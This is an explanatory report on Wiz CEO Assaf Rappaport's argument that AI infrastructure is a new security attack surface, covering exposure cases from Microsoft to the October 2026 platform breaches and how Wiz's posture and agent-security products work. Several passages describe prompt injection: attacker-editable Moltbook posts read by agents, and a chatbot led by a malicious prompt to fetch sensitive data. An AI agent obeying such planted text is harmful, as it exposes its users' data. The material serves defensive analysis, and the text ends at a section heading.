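# Assaf Rappaport on AI infrastructure as a new security attack surface

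## What Rappaport has said about AI and the early cloud

Assaf Rappaport is co-founder and chief executive of Wiz, which sells software for finding security weaknesses in cloud systems. Google bought Wiz in March 2026 for $32 billion. Rappaport and his colleagues argue that businesses are adopting artificial intelligence much as they once adopted the cloud, quickly and ahead of their security teams. In their view, AI infrastructure (the storage, computers, accounts, software and services that train and run AI models) is a new attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to enter a system or take data from it. Wiz has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software to address the problem.

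### What the cloud changed

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Before the cloud, a programmer who needed a new server had to request one, and the security team had a chance to object while someone bought the machine, installed it and connected it to the company network. A programmer with a cloud account can create the same server in minutes without asking the security team, and often does so without telling them.

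*Kid Wiz* (Konrad, 2023), a Forbes profile of Rappaport, quotes Wiz's chief technology officer and co-founder, Ami Luttwak, as saying that security teams have to "take responsibility for something they don't really own" as a result. In a Scotiabank interview, a Wiz speaker listed in the transcript as "AL" (evidently Luttwak again) attributed the change to speed and to the number of people who now build applications. He compared the old way of working to putting up a building over two years, with an inspector visiting late in the job. If the building takes only an afternoon, there is no obvious time for that visit.

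The typical accident in this environment is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system open even though its software may have no flaw. The standard example is a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read because somebody chose the wrong setting or never checked it. The folder works as designed, so there is no bug for an update to fix.

Many of these mistakes are harmless alone. A server that the whole internet can reach may be fine, and so may an account with wide permissions. But if that account is on that server, and there is also a known flaw that nobody has fixed, an intruder has a route from the internet to the company's customer records, which security people call an attack path. Wiz calls the mixture a "toxic combination", as quoted in ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes* (2026). A large company's cloud can hold hundreds of software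 components, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz closes mammoth $1B round at $12B valuation* (2024), so finding a toxic combination by hand is slow.

Posture management arose as the answer. It means continuously checking how systems are set up, so that a company can find and fix weaknesses before an attack. The cloud made the problem worse, but it also made this checking practical, because the provider keeps a record of every system a customer has created, with its settings, and a program with the right permissions can read all of it. Wiz used this approach. As Konrad described it, a customer handed over its AWS or Azure credentials, and within minutes Wiz could check the connections between the customer's systems and the outside world. The industry calls this "agentless" scanning, because nobody has to install a small program (an "agent", here unrelated to AI) on each machine. Luttwak compared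 it to checking an office building with thousands of windows and hundreds of doors, where Wiz tries them all and then puts the unlocked ones nearest the ground or a fire escape at the top of its list.

The ranking matters as much as the scanning. A list of ten thousand open windows is not much use to anyone.

### From Adallom to Google

Rappaport had worked on a version of this problem before. In 2012 he and his co-founders started Adallom. According to Lev-Ram (2025), in *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble*, its product monitored how companies used the online applications then spreading through the workplace. It first covered files in Microsoft's SharePoint, then services such as Dropbox and Salesforce. Employees were putting company data into these services, and companies needed to keep track of it.

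Microsoft bought Adallom for $320 million in 2015. Rappaport led Microsoft's cloud security group, which by Lev-Ram's account grew from nothing into a $1.5 billion business, and later ran the company's research and development in Israel. He left in early 2020 and founded Wiz with Luttwak, Yinon Costica and Roy Reznik, his colleagues from Adallom and from Israeli military intelligence. They first planned a narrower tool for securing cloud networks, but Stephen Ward, then head of information security at Home Depot, told them it was a bad idea. He wanted a single product that could show him his entire cloud, so they built one.

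Rappaport has sold protection during three waves of hurried adoption, first of online applications, then of the cloud, and now of AI. He is probably repeating his diagnosis partly from experience and partly from habit, since it has twice been profitable for him.

Rappaport turned down Google's first offer for Wiz, $23 billion, in July 2024. The two companies agreed on $32 billion in March 2025, and Google (2026) announced on 11 March 2026 that it had completed the purchase. Wiz kept its name and promised to continue serving customers of Google's rivals.

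### The statements in order

Rappaport's earliest statement about exposed AI data is a brief remark in the Forbes profile of August 2023. Konrad paraphrases him as saying that Wiz had recently found 33 terabytes of training data, the material from which an AI model learns, that one customer had left "exposed to the world". Rappaport did not name the customer, and the profile does not cover how the data came to be exposed or whether anyone took it. The figure is close to the 38 terabytes that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed, a case that Wiz's own researchers discovered, but nothing in the profile connects the two. The profile also describes companies rushing data into the cloud to feed AI models, but that description is Konrad's, not Rappaport's.

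The plainest version of the comparison with the cloud came three months later, in November 2023, from Costica, the co-founder in charge of product, rather than from Rappaport. Wiz was launching AI security posture management (AI-SPM), which applies posture management to AI services, models and training data. In the press release, Costica said that "AI adoption today mirrors where cloud was several years ago", and that almost everyone was using AI but very few organisations had a process for governing it. Wiz's unsigned launch post has nearly the same sentence about the cloud but puts the gap at "5-10 years". Rappaport may well have shared this view.

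Rappaport's next recorded remarks are about the cloud. In February 2024 he spoke to CRN, a trade publication for firms that resell technology, about recruiting more such firms to sell Wiz. CRN's *Wiz Aims For ‘Huge’ Channel Push With Exec Hires, Partner Recruitment* (2024) has him and Wiz's new president, Dali Rajic, jointly pointing to demand for tools that protect cloud systems and the use of generative AI. Rappaport's own words were "Cloud is the next infrastructure for the organization", even though Wiz had by then been selling an AI security product for three months. The article's fuller remarks about AI, on companies' worries over sensitive data and on how large AI-SPM would become, come from CRN's reporter and an executive at a reseller. I would not infer much from Rappaport's emphasis on the cloud, since he was talking to people who sell cloud software.

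Investors were drawing the parallel more freely. In *Investing in Wiz*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz when it invested in the company, Wang (2024) placed generative AI in a series of upheavals, from the internet through the cloud, each of which brought a surge of threats. At a Fortune conference that July, Rappaport talked about mergers in the security industry and credited Wiz's growth to the pandemic, which had pushed companies to move to the cloud quickly. Mathews (2024) does not mention AI risk in an account of his remarks, *Wiz CEO says ‘consolidation in the security market is truly a necessity’*.

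By March 2025, when he announced Wiz's sale to Google, Rappaport was routinely mentioning cloud and AI together. He wrote on Wiz's blog that both companies wanted security to become easier "so more organizations can adopt and use cloud and AI securely". He added that attackers were already using the newest technology to move faster. But his description of Wiz in that day's webcast, as recorded in RedMonk's *Gee Wiz* (2025), was about "securing everything built and run in any cloud" and did not mention AI.

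Rappaport made his own comparison a year later, when the sale was completed. "Cloud once transformed how fast teams could build. AI is doing it again", he wrote in Wiz's *It’s Official*. He added that applications now went from idea to working product in minutes, so Wiz had to protect customers "at the speed of AI". The text of the post has no byline, but CTech's *The day after the deal* attributes it to Rappaport and reports separate messages from Costica and Reznik.

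Rappaport's comparison is about pace, which is different from Costica's point about governance, that people are using the technology and hardly anyone has rules for it. A company could have excellent rules for AI and still build faster than its security team can check, and another could build slowly and not know what it owns. Wiz offers both companies the same product, which may be why people there have had little reason to separate the two claims.

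Rappaport's latest statement in this series is *Wiz’s First 6 Months as Part of Google*, which he wrote nearly six months after the sale closed, so around the end of August 2026. He wrote on Wiz's blog that the industry's rate of change was "at an all-time high". Much of the post concerns AI agents, systems that take actions with tools and accounts as well as producing text. Customers build agents that need protection, so Wiz now covers the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce platforms they build them on. Wiz has also built its own agents for defence. One probes a customer's systems for weaknesses, another traces a weakness back to the source code and proposes a repair, and a third investigates signs of an attack.

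Rappaport said that nearly 90% of Wiz's customers were using its AI-powered security features, and that the number of AI workloads scanned and protected by Google Cloud's security platform had risen by more than 45% in a quarter. The first figure measures how customers defend themselves and does not measure how exposed their AI is. The second could reflect more AI, more customers, or existing customers turning on more scanning, and Rappaport did not break it down.

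His co-founders were more emphatic that year. At Google's spring conference, Costica told ITPro that the goal for 2026 was to automate every security process Wiz knew of, "because that's the only way to go". In June, Luttwak said AI was affecting cybersecurity faster than he had expected, according to Globes' *Wiz cofounder* (2026).

Between 2023 and 2026, as the technology and Wiz's products changed, Rappaport's emphasis moved from large amounts of exposed data to the speed of building and the behaviour of agents. This comparison is tentative because the evidence for his 2023 view is a single paraphrased sentence in a magazine. He was also still raising exposed data in March 2026, when the first discovery he listed was an open database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database had leaked millions of the keys that programs use to log in to one another.

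### The argument in steps

Rappaport has never set out this argument step by step. Wiz's unsigned 2023 launch post comes closest. The version below follows that post and adds the steps it leaves out.

1. Organisations adopt AI faster than they learn to govern it. Wiz's researchers found that over 62% of organisations were using at least one AI cloud service. That is a figure for use. For the other half of the claim, that very few had a process to govern AI, the post has no number at all.

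2. Systems that the security team cannot see tend to have bad settings. Developers and data scientists add AI services without telling anyone, which produces shadow AI: AI tools in use without the security team's knowledge or approval. Nobody reviews the settings of a system that nobody knows about, so mistakes stay in place. The mechanism is believable, but the post offers no comparison between the settings of hidden systems and those of known ones.

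3. Bad settings expose data and models. Here there are actual cases, Rappaport's 33 terabytes among them. Theft is only part of the danger, since an outsider who can alter training data may also be able to alter what the model learns.

4. The remedy that worked for the cloud will therefore work for AI. It has three parts: an inventory of everything in use, enough context to tell which weaknesses join up into an attack path, and repairs by the developers who built the system.

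This concern is older than Wiz's AI products. The summary of an early post under Rappaport's name describes the cloud as "too big and unwieldy for most companies to effectively manage on their own". The same description, applied to AI, would also fit the 2023 launch.

RedMonk, an outside analyst firm whose clients include AWS and Google Cloud, reached a similar practical conclusion with a simpler argument. It argued in 2025 that AI makes misconfigurations and data leaks more serious, so companies need to get better at the security they already know how to do. This argument holds even if AI is not a new kind of target. An open storage folder is exposed in the same way it was in 2015, but its contents are worth more. If most AI failures are like this, the cloud's remedy applies almost unchanged, because the faulty part belongs to the cloud.

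The inference in the last step is harder to justify when agents are involved. A scan can show that an agent has access to the payroll database. But whether the agent will misuse that access can depend on what it reads while working, which no setting records in advance. That reading can include prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted to make a model follow the attacker's instructions.

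Rappaport's emphasis on speed raises another problem with the remedy. An inventory goes out of date as systems change, and a repair that waits a week for a developer leaves the system open for that week. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, said at the spring conference that attackers had cut the time between breaking in and handing access to a second group from eight hours to 22 seconds, according to ITPro. If that is anywhere near typical, finding a flaw and emailing the system's owner is too slow, which would explain why Wiz went from selling a list of problems to selling agents that work through the list.

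## How AI data and systems become exposed

Real cases support Wiz's claim that bad settings expose AI data and models, and Wiz's own researchers found many of them. Most began with a mistake in a storage account, a database or a permission, and had little to do with the AI models themselves.

### Data left open

Microsoft's AI research division offered image-recognition models for download on a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The page linked to the model files in an Azure storage account. The link was a shared access signature (SAS) token, a web address that lets anyone who has it open whatever it covers. The person who makes the link chooses what it covers, what the holder can do there and when it expires.

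The researchers got all of these choices wrong, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Their link gave full control of the entire storage account, rather than read access to the models alone, and was valid until October 2051. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021, and somebody extended it by thirty years the day after it expired.

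Full control was worse than read access because other people were downloading and running these files. The models were in a format that can carry code, which runs when someone loads the model. An intruder could have replaced a model with a doctored copy, and researchers who trusted Microsoft's page would have run the intruder's code on their own machines. Neither company reported that anyone had done this. Microsoft (2023) concluded that its customers had faced no risk and that the backups belonged to two former employees, but did not discuss the write access.

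The storage account looked private from its settings. Users create this kind of token on their own computers, and Azure keeps no list of the tokens in circulation. But Microsoft's scanner for leaked secrets in its public code did find this link, and the finding was marked as a false alarm. This is therefore an imperfect example of an accident in a system that the security team could not see, because Microsoft had the warning and failed to act on it.

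Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. Microsoft then fixed the fault behind the false alarm and extended its detection to any such link that grants too much access or expires too late. Wiz recommended keeping files meant for the public in a separate storage account, so that a bad link could expose only those files.

Luttwak told The Record that such cases are "increasingly hard to monitor and avoid" because AI needs large sets of data, which many teams handle and share. AI teams probably do share more data than most, but the same link would have exposed an accounts department's spreadsheets just as easily.

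DeepSeek made the simpler mistake of leaving a database open to the internet without a password. Wiz's researchers found it in January 2025, when the Chinese AI company's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, within minutes of starting to examine its internet-facing systems. The database held over a million lines of logs, or records of software activity, dating from 6 January. According to Wiz, they included users' chats with DeepSeek's models, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database.

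DeepSeek closed the database promptly once Wiz told it. The million log lines do not correspond to a million conversations, and Wiz did not say how many users were affected. Its researchers did not run the more intrusive tests, so they did not confirm their warning that an attacker might have taken passwords and files from the server. Leaving a database open is an old mistake, but AI made the contents more sensitive because a chatbot's logs hold whatever people have typed to it.

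Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is an example of how data can be exposed when AI writes the software. Its founder said that he had written none of the code himself and had "vibe-coded" the site, which means describing an application to an AI model and letting the model write the program. The site stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting company. Every visitor's browser received a key to the database, which is normal for Supabase and safe as long as the database has rules about which records each visitor may see. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so any visitor could use the key to access everything in it.

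Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives more exact counts than Rappaport, who later mentioned millions of keys. The database held 1.5 million keys, each of which gave control of one agent's account on Moltbook. About 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of roughly 88 each. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts, so a mistake at Moltbook exposed accounts at another company. Wiz's headline figure of 35,000 email addresses is hard to reconcile with the two sets of records it describes, one covering more than 17,000 owners and the other containing 29,631 further addresses, unless many of the owners had no address on file.

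Outsiders could also change Moltbook's data, as Wiz's researchers proved by editing a live post. Because the site's readers are AI agents, an attacker could have used this access for prompt injection. The repair took four rounds over about three hours on the night of 31 January 2026, because each fix led the researchers to another opening. After the first round, outsiders could no longer read the agents' keys but could still rewrite posts.

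A hurried human programmer could have forgotten the same rules, but AI may make the mistake more common because a model that omits a safeguard once is likely to omit it again for the next customer. Wiz reported in September 2025 that about one in five organisations using vibe-coding platforms had applications with these recurring weaknesses. The share of applications affected could be much lower, since the figure counts any organisation with at least one.

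### A flaw in shared hardware

A different setting could have prevented all three exposures. NVIDIAScape, which Wiz disclosed in July 2025, was instead a flaw in the software.

The processors that run AI models are expensive, so cloud companies often let several customers share one machine. Each customer's program runs in a container, a package with its own files that should not be able to see the rest of the machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a program, connects the container to the processor. To do this, part of the toolkit has to run outside the container with full control of the machine, and that part relied on information from inside the container, which the customer controls. A hostile customer could have used this to take over the machine and then, as Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains, steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on it.

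In its post, Wiz calls the cause a "subtle misconfiguration" in the toolkit. By the definition used here, it was a software flaw, because the error was in NVIDIA's product and the main remedy was a new version. The distinction is a little blurred, since customers who could not update at once could switch off the faulty feature. Still, the two kinds of failure need different work. No update would have closed Microsoft's link, and a cloud company with carefully chosen settings could still have been running NVIDIA's faulty code.

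Wiz warned against using internet exposure to decide which machines to protect from this flaw first, as security teams tend to do, because the attack arrives inside a container that the machine runs.

Wiz's researchers reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA announced the fix on 15 July. NVIDIAScape was a serious danger, but it had no known victims as of 18 July. On that date, an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before, and had used comparable flaws to reach customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz advised companies to put a stronger barrier around containers, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

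### The attacks of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers got through a barrier of this sort at Railway, a service that builds and runs programs for its customers. On 30 October, in a Wiz blog post titled *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) listed nine AI developer platforms that had disclosed incidents that month: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By 3 November they had added NVIDIA's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack.

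These platforms are attractive to attackers because they hold customers' account keys. A program that uses a paid AI model needs a key to the customer's account with the model's provider, and the customer usually stores that key on the platform in the program's settings. An attacker who breaks into one platform can collect the keys of thousands of customers.

Railway published the fullest account of a break-in. It had been building several customers' programs on the same machine, each isolated from the others. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that on 20 October an attacker used a previously unknown flaw to partly escape this isolation and read some of the machine's files. One file held a credential that the build machines used to log in to other Railway systems. Railway intended the credential only for finishing builds, but the internal system that scheduled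 builds also accepted it, and that system's records contained customers' secrets. The attacker also copied Railway's source code and searched it for other ways in.

Railway's engineers received an alarm six and a half hours after the first break-in and got the attacker out the next morning. The attacker had obtained secrets from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway replaced its internal credentials, logged every user out and restricted what the build machines could reach. A software flaw had let the attacker in, but the damage spread because a credential worked where it should not have. This is the kind of attack path Wiz describes, except that nobody could have listed its first link in advance.

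Less is known about the others. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning traced their incidents to stolen credentials, Warp suspected an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier connecting the incidents. Three of the companies reported signs that the attacker had used a swarm of AI agents, which might explain how so many platforms were breached in one month. But most of the investigations were still open when Read and McCarthy wrote.

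Zeabur had an earlier breach in August. The attacker got in through a flaw in NextChat, an application for talking to AI models that was running on the platform, then found a key that gave full control of Zeabur's Amazon cloud account. Zeabur (2026) explained that the key was in the stored settings of an internal service. The OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) classes the event as an AI incident, partly because users had to pay for the thieves' use of their keys. Zeabur offered them compensation. After the October breach, it announced that it was closing down.

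The attacks continued on 12 November, when an attacker broke into Defang, another service for running programs, through a tool its staff used for testing. Defang (2026) admitted that the tool had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used those permissions to run code in the company's build system, copied its credentials and then downloaded its main database. Defang confirmed the theft eleven days later.

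The thieves mostly wanted free use of expensive models. The security industry calls this crime LLMjacking, after "large language model". Providers bill the key's owner for the amount of text a model handles, so a thief can sell access to the best models cheaply while the owner pays. Some buyers want the models' answers in bulk to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Railway believed its attacker wanted AI keys for this market.

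Read and McCarthy followed two stolen business keys. Within half an hour of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request. For days afterwards the keys carried only a trickle of requests, apparently from a program checking that they were still valid. Then, over thirty hours, the thief used one of them to make about 800,000 requests, more than seven a second. About 90% succeeded, and most of those went to Anthropic's costly Opus models. The victim in such a case may have done nothing wrong in its own cloud, since the key leaked from a supplier. Tighter limits on the key would still have helped, because it let the thief spread requests across data centres around the world, so the provider's traffic limits blocked only about 6% of them.

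The attackers here were after AI, and they may have used AI tools to get it. Read and McCarthy also mention an allegation that thieves used keys stored on Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency.

### Shadow AI and the adoption figures

None of the accounts above traces a breach to shadow AI. Wiz's 2023 launch post moves from shadow AI to the Microsoft leak within a few sentences, but Microsoft's scanner had found the link that exposed the data. Shadow AI may well have caused breaches elsewhere, but the evidence for it is mostly figures on how many organisations use AI at all.

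Shadow AI includes coding assistants that developers install, as well as the cloud services they add. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) found at least one coding assistant in 71% of organisations, and notes that in most cases the developers had brought it in themselves. A company can also acquire AI without anyone there choosing it, when it comes inside other companies' software. Of the organisations that ran AI models on their own systems, 68% had at least some models that arrived this way, and 18% had no other kind.

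Wiz's main adoption figure is the share of organisations with at least one AI cloud service. It was 62% in the launch post and over 70% in Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2024* (2024). The 2026 report gives 74% for early 2025 and at least 81% for early 2026. The first increase could easily reflect a difference in method rather than growth, because Wiz collected the data behind the 70% throughout 2023, the same year it published the 62%.

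The 81% includes any company that uses AI services, whether it has one forgotten experiment or a thousand working systems. In the 2024 report, 32% of organisations had fewer than ten instances of these services, which Wiz took as a sign that they were still experimenting. The 81% also combines approved and unapproved use, so a company whose security team had reviewed every AI service counts the same as one whose team had reviewed none. The figure therefore shows how many companies could have shadow AI, but not how common it is.

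Wiz drew the 2024 figures from more than 150,000 cloud accounts and the 2026 figures from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments. It does not explain how it chose these accounts and environments, but they presumably belong mostly to its customers, since Wiz needs access to an environment to inspect it. Such companies already rely on the cloud and pay for a security product, so they probably use more AI than businesses in general. But the method also misses some AI use, such as an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot on a personal account. Wiz calls the 2026 figures lower-bound estimates and warns against treating them as a measure of worldwide adoption. It is less careful on the web page where it offers the report, claiming that 90% of organisations run their own AI models. In the report, 90% run some kind of AI software and 63% run models.

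One Wiz figure comes close to measuring shadow AI. In a 2025 survey by Wiz and Gatepoint Research, 87% of respondents said they were using AI services, and 25% said they could not see which ones were running in their environment. This supports the argument only weakly, because Wiz's *AI Is Everywhere—But Security Teams Are Still Catching Up* puts the sample at 96 organisations, so the 25% is about two dozen answers. The figure also suggests that most respondents thought they could see their AI, which fits poorly with Wiz's claim that very few organisations had a process to govern it. Those respondents might have been wrong, since people cannot report tools they don't know about.

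The outside research that Wiz quotes also measures adoption, so it does not settle the question. For example, GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, reports that 80% of new developers on its site use one within their first week. A better test would compare the AI tools employees use with those their security team has approved, and would be run by someone with no security product to sell.

Figures for exposure are rarer and lower than figures for use. In the 2026 report, 80% of environments had a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that connects AI models to tools and data. Of those environments, 5% had an MCP server that was reachable from the internet. The share with a server open to anyone may be smaller, because an internet-facing server can still require a password.

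### The cases by cause

In the table, "yes" means that the same mistake could have done much the same harm in a system with no AI in it.

| Case | Cause | Possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Bad setting: a sharing link that covered too much | Yes, apart from the risk of doctored models |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Bad setting: a database with no password | Yes, though chat logs made the contents more sensitive |
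| Moltbook, 2026 | Bad setting: no access rules, in an application that AI wrote | The leak, yes; planting instructions for agents, no |
| NVIDIAScape, 2025 | Software flaw in a tool for sharing processors | Yes, in other container software |
| Zeabur, August 2026 | Software flaw in an AI chat application, then a powerful key among stored settings | Yes, through a flaw in another application |
| Railway, October 2026 | Software flaw, then a credential that worked too widely | Yes, but AI keys were the likely motive |
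| Defang, November 2026 | Bad setting: a testing tool with too many permissions | Yes |

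## How Wiz's AI security posture management works

Four of the seven cases in the table began with a bad setting, the kind of mistake Wiz designed AI-SPM to find. Wiz released AI-SPM on 16 November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), as an addition to its cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP), which combines several kinds of cloud-security checks. Little of the technology was new, because Wiz already listed its customers' cloud systems, checked their settings, searched them for sensitive data and traced attack paths. AI-SPM extended all of this to AI.

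### The inventory

A customer first gives Wiz permission to read its cloud accounts. The scan is agentless, like Wiz's older ones. Agentless scanners usually search a copy of a machine's disk made by the cloud provider, so they can find an AI library on a server without running anything there. They cannot find anything in an unconnected account or on an employee's laptop.

Wiz compiles what it reads into an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), an inventory of the AI services, models and software libraries in use. If a data scientist starts using Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models, Bedrock appears in the inventory, and the security team can mark it as approved, unwanted or unreviewed. "Unreviewed" is probably the most useful label against shadow AI, because it gives the team a list of what it still has to review. As Wiz describes them, these are only labels, so someone still has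 to switch off an unwanted service.

In the same launch post, Wiz promised customers "unconditional visibility", but by 2026 it had conceded that conventional scanning alone cannot identify the components of some custom-built AI applications. A scanner can recognise Bedrock because Amazon records it by name, but a program that a company's engineers wrote to call a model may look like any other program. The inventory can also overstate use, since a library may stay installed on a server for years without anyone running it.

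### Settings and data

Wiz then checks the settings of each AI service against a list of rules. A model endpoint, the address where programs send requests to a model, fails if its owner has not turned on encryption. A notebook, an online workspace where data scientists write and run code, fails if it has a public internet address. The customer gets a list of the failures and the systems they belong to.

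A rule catches only mistakes that its author thought of, in settings that the provider records. Microsoft's link, for example, would have been hard to find with a settings check alone, because Azure had no record of it. Rules can also produce findings that turn out not to matter, such as a notebook that a company gave a public address on purpose and protected in some other way.

Settings do not show what data a system contains, so Wiz uses data security posture management (DSPM), which searches stored files for sensitive material and checks who can access it. The AI version searches training data and marks the datasets that contain sensitive material. Software like this tends to detect data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, better than it detects a confidential memo. It can also flag harmless data. Palo Alto Networks' *Feature enhancements*, a list of changes to a rival product,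 includes a way for customers to report such errors. Wiz gave no error rate for its own search at launch.

### A worked example of an attack path

Wiz combines these findings in what it calls the Security Graph. Each system, account and data store is a point on the graph, and a line between two points means someone who controls one can reach the other. An attack path is a route along these lines.

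The company in this example is invented. It has 1,000 cloud servers, and a scan produces 190 findings:

- 50 servers have a public internet address. A stranger can reach them but still needs a way past the login page.
- 100 servers run a program with a known flaw, which gives control of the server to anyone who can send it a request. Most of them have no public address, so an attacker would already have to be inside the company's network.
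- 40 servers use an account that can read the training data, which includes customer records. The data scientists need this access, and it does no harm while they are the only ones using it.

One notebook server is on all three lists. A stranger can find its address, use the flaw to take control and then read the customer records through the server's own account, all without a password. Each finding was moderate on its own, but together they let anyone on the internet take the data. The company should fix this server today, and the other 187 findings can probably wait.

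If the weaknesses fell on servers at random, the expected number of servers with all three would be 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04, or 0.2, so the company would most likely have none. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because one hurried team can easily make all three on the same server. The graph is useful because the list of complete paths will still usually be far shorter than the list of findings.

Removing any one link breaks the path. If the company takes away the public address, the stranger cannot reach the server. If it repairs the flaw, the stranger gets no further than the login page. If it stops the account from reading the training data, the stranger can still take over the server but cannot get the customer records from it. The company can choose the easiest repair. Removing the address might take five minutes, while restricting the account could stop a training job halfway through.

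The easiest repair leaves the other two weaknesses in place, and an attacker who gets into the network another way could still use them. The graph also leaves out any link that Wiz has not found, such as an unknown flaw like the one at Railway. Restricting the account has the advantage of protecting the records whichever flaw the attacker uses to take over the server.

The launch product presented its results on a dashboard for AI developers, with the most serious risks at the top.

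### From OpenAI accounts to AI agents

At first, AI-SPM covered the large cloud providers' AI services. Around January 2024, Wiz added a connection to OpenAI's developer platform, where companies build assistants and fine-tune models (train existing models further on their own data). The connection reads the customer's list of models, assistants, fine-tuning jobs and users, and searches the training data for secrets.

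Wiz gave examples of attack paths from AI to the cloud and from the cloud to AI. In the first, a company fine-tunes a model on files that happen to contain a key to its Amazon account, and anyone who extracts the key could make themselves an administrator of that account. In the second, a badly protected cloud server holds the company's OpenAI key, which a thief could use at the company's expense. The second example resembles the later thefts of October 2026, but those thieves found the keys on suppliers' platforms, which a scan of the customer's own cloud would not have covered.

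At its Wizdom conference in November 2025, Wiz added a view of each AI agent's model, tools and data, so that security teams could judge how much damage a hijacked agent might do. Wiz also began checking whether customers had turned on their cloud provider's guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. The check can't confirm that a filter will stop a particular attack.

In March 2026 Wiz introduced the AI Application Protection Platform (AI-APP), which Techzine's *Google Cloud and Wiz build multi-cloud platform on top of Security Graph* (2026) describes as essentially a further development of CNAPP. Wiz's scanner could not interpret some custom-built applications, so Wiz now has an AI model read them and list their parts. AI-APP also sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as read data, run code or change the company's infrastructure, since an agent that can delete servers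 is a greater risk than one that can only look up opening hours.

Wiz expanded its coverage again at Google's conference in April. It added the agent-building platforms that Rappaport later mentioned, which Costica called "a second set of new clouds", as quoted in CRN's *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026* (2026). The AI-BOM now also listed coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Another feature checks code as an AI model writes it and can stop developers from sending faulty code to their company's shared repository. To show the need for this, Wiz wrote that 20% of applications built with AI coding tools had material security issues. Its September 2025 figure was one in five *organisations*, a much weaker claim, and Wiz did not explain whether it had done a new study.

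The April post also included the promise "No more shadow AI". Seven months later, on 18 November, Wiz had another product for the same purpose, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026). This suggests that the larger inventory had not solved the problem.

### Agents that test, repair and investigate

The three defensive agents Rappaport wrote about are called Red, Green and Blue, and Wiz announced them alongside AI-APP. By late April the Blue Agent was generally available and the other two were in public preview.

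Wiz demonstrated its Red, Green and Blue Agents on a company's chatbot. The Red Agent, which plays the attacker, bypassed the login and extracted personal and financial data from the chatbot. This proved that an outsider could exploit a weakness that an ordinary scan would only have reported as possible. The Green Agent traced the cause, identified the developer responsible and wrote instructions for the repair. Meanwhile, the Blue Agent investigated suspicious activity on the machine running the chatbot to find out whether a real attacker had already got in.

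The Red Agent also has an advantage over a human tester working from outside because it can use the data Wiz already has from inside the customer's cloud, as ITPro reported. Its findings go back to the Security Graph, according to Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI*, so the customer can see what lies behind the weak point.

Customers decide how much the agents may do on their own. They can let the Green Agent make high-confidence repairs automatically, such as closing a storage folder to the public, and send less certain ones to a developer for approval. Some automatic repairs will be wrong, for example when the folder holds the pictures for a public website.

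To use automatic repair, customers must trust Wiz with permission to change their systems, whereas the 2023 scan needed only to read them. This makes Wiz's own access more valuable to an attacker.

### Watching systems while they run

Wiz has to monitor running systems to detect an attack in progress, because checking settings only shows what an attacker could do. The difference between the two methods is greatest when every setting is as its owner intended.

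An attack on customers of Qubole, a data-processing company, was of this kind. The customers had set up their Amazon accounts to trust Qubole's account so that its service could work with their data. According to *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), an attacker used credentials from Qubole's account between 14 and 26 October 2026 to enter several customers' clouds, collect secrets and read stored files. Sentra, another security company, noticed suspicious activity at several of its own customers and alerted Wiz. A posture check could have listed Qubole's account as trusted beforehand and perhaps flagged that it could reach too much, but it could not have shown that an attacker was using the account's credentials on 14 October.

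AI agents make such activity harder to spot because their normal work and an attack can look alike. In an example that Wiz published with AI-APP, an attacker gets past a chatbot's login and sends it a malicious prompt. The chatbot processes the prompt as usual and runs code to fetch sensitive data, which its makers built it to do. The cloud's records show an account reading files it is allowed to read. AI-APP therefore collects and links records from the model, the machine running the agent and the cloud account, so that an investigator can see that the malicious prompt led to the download.

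Monitoring a machine closely requires software installed on it. Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz* describes a sensor that can detect and block attacks. Customers have to install the sensor wherever they need it, which makes it less convenient than the agentless scan.

An alarm also comes after the attack has begun, sometimes hours later, as at Railway. Google wants to shorten the delay by feeding data from running systems into the Security Graph and starting automated hunts for intruders. Google says these hunts can isolate a threat in real time, according to *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026).

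### Rivals and the claim to be first

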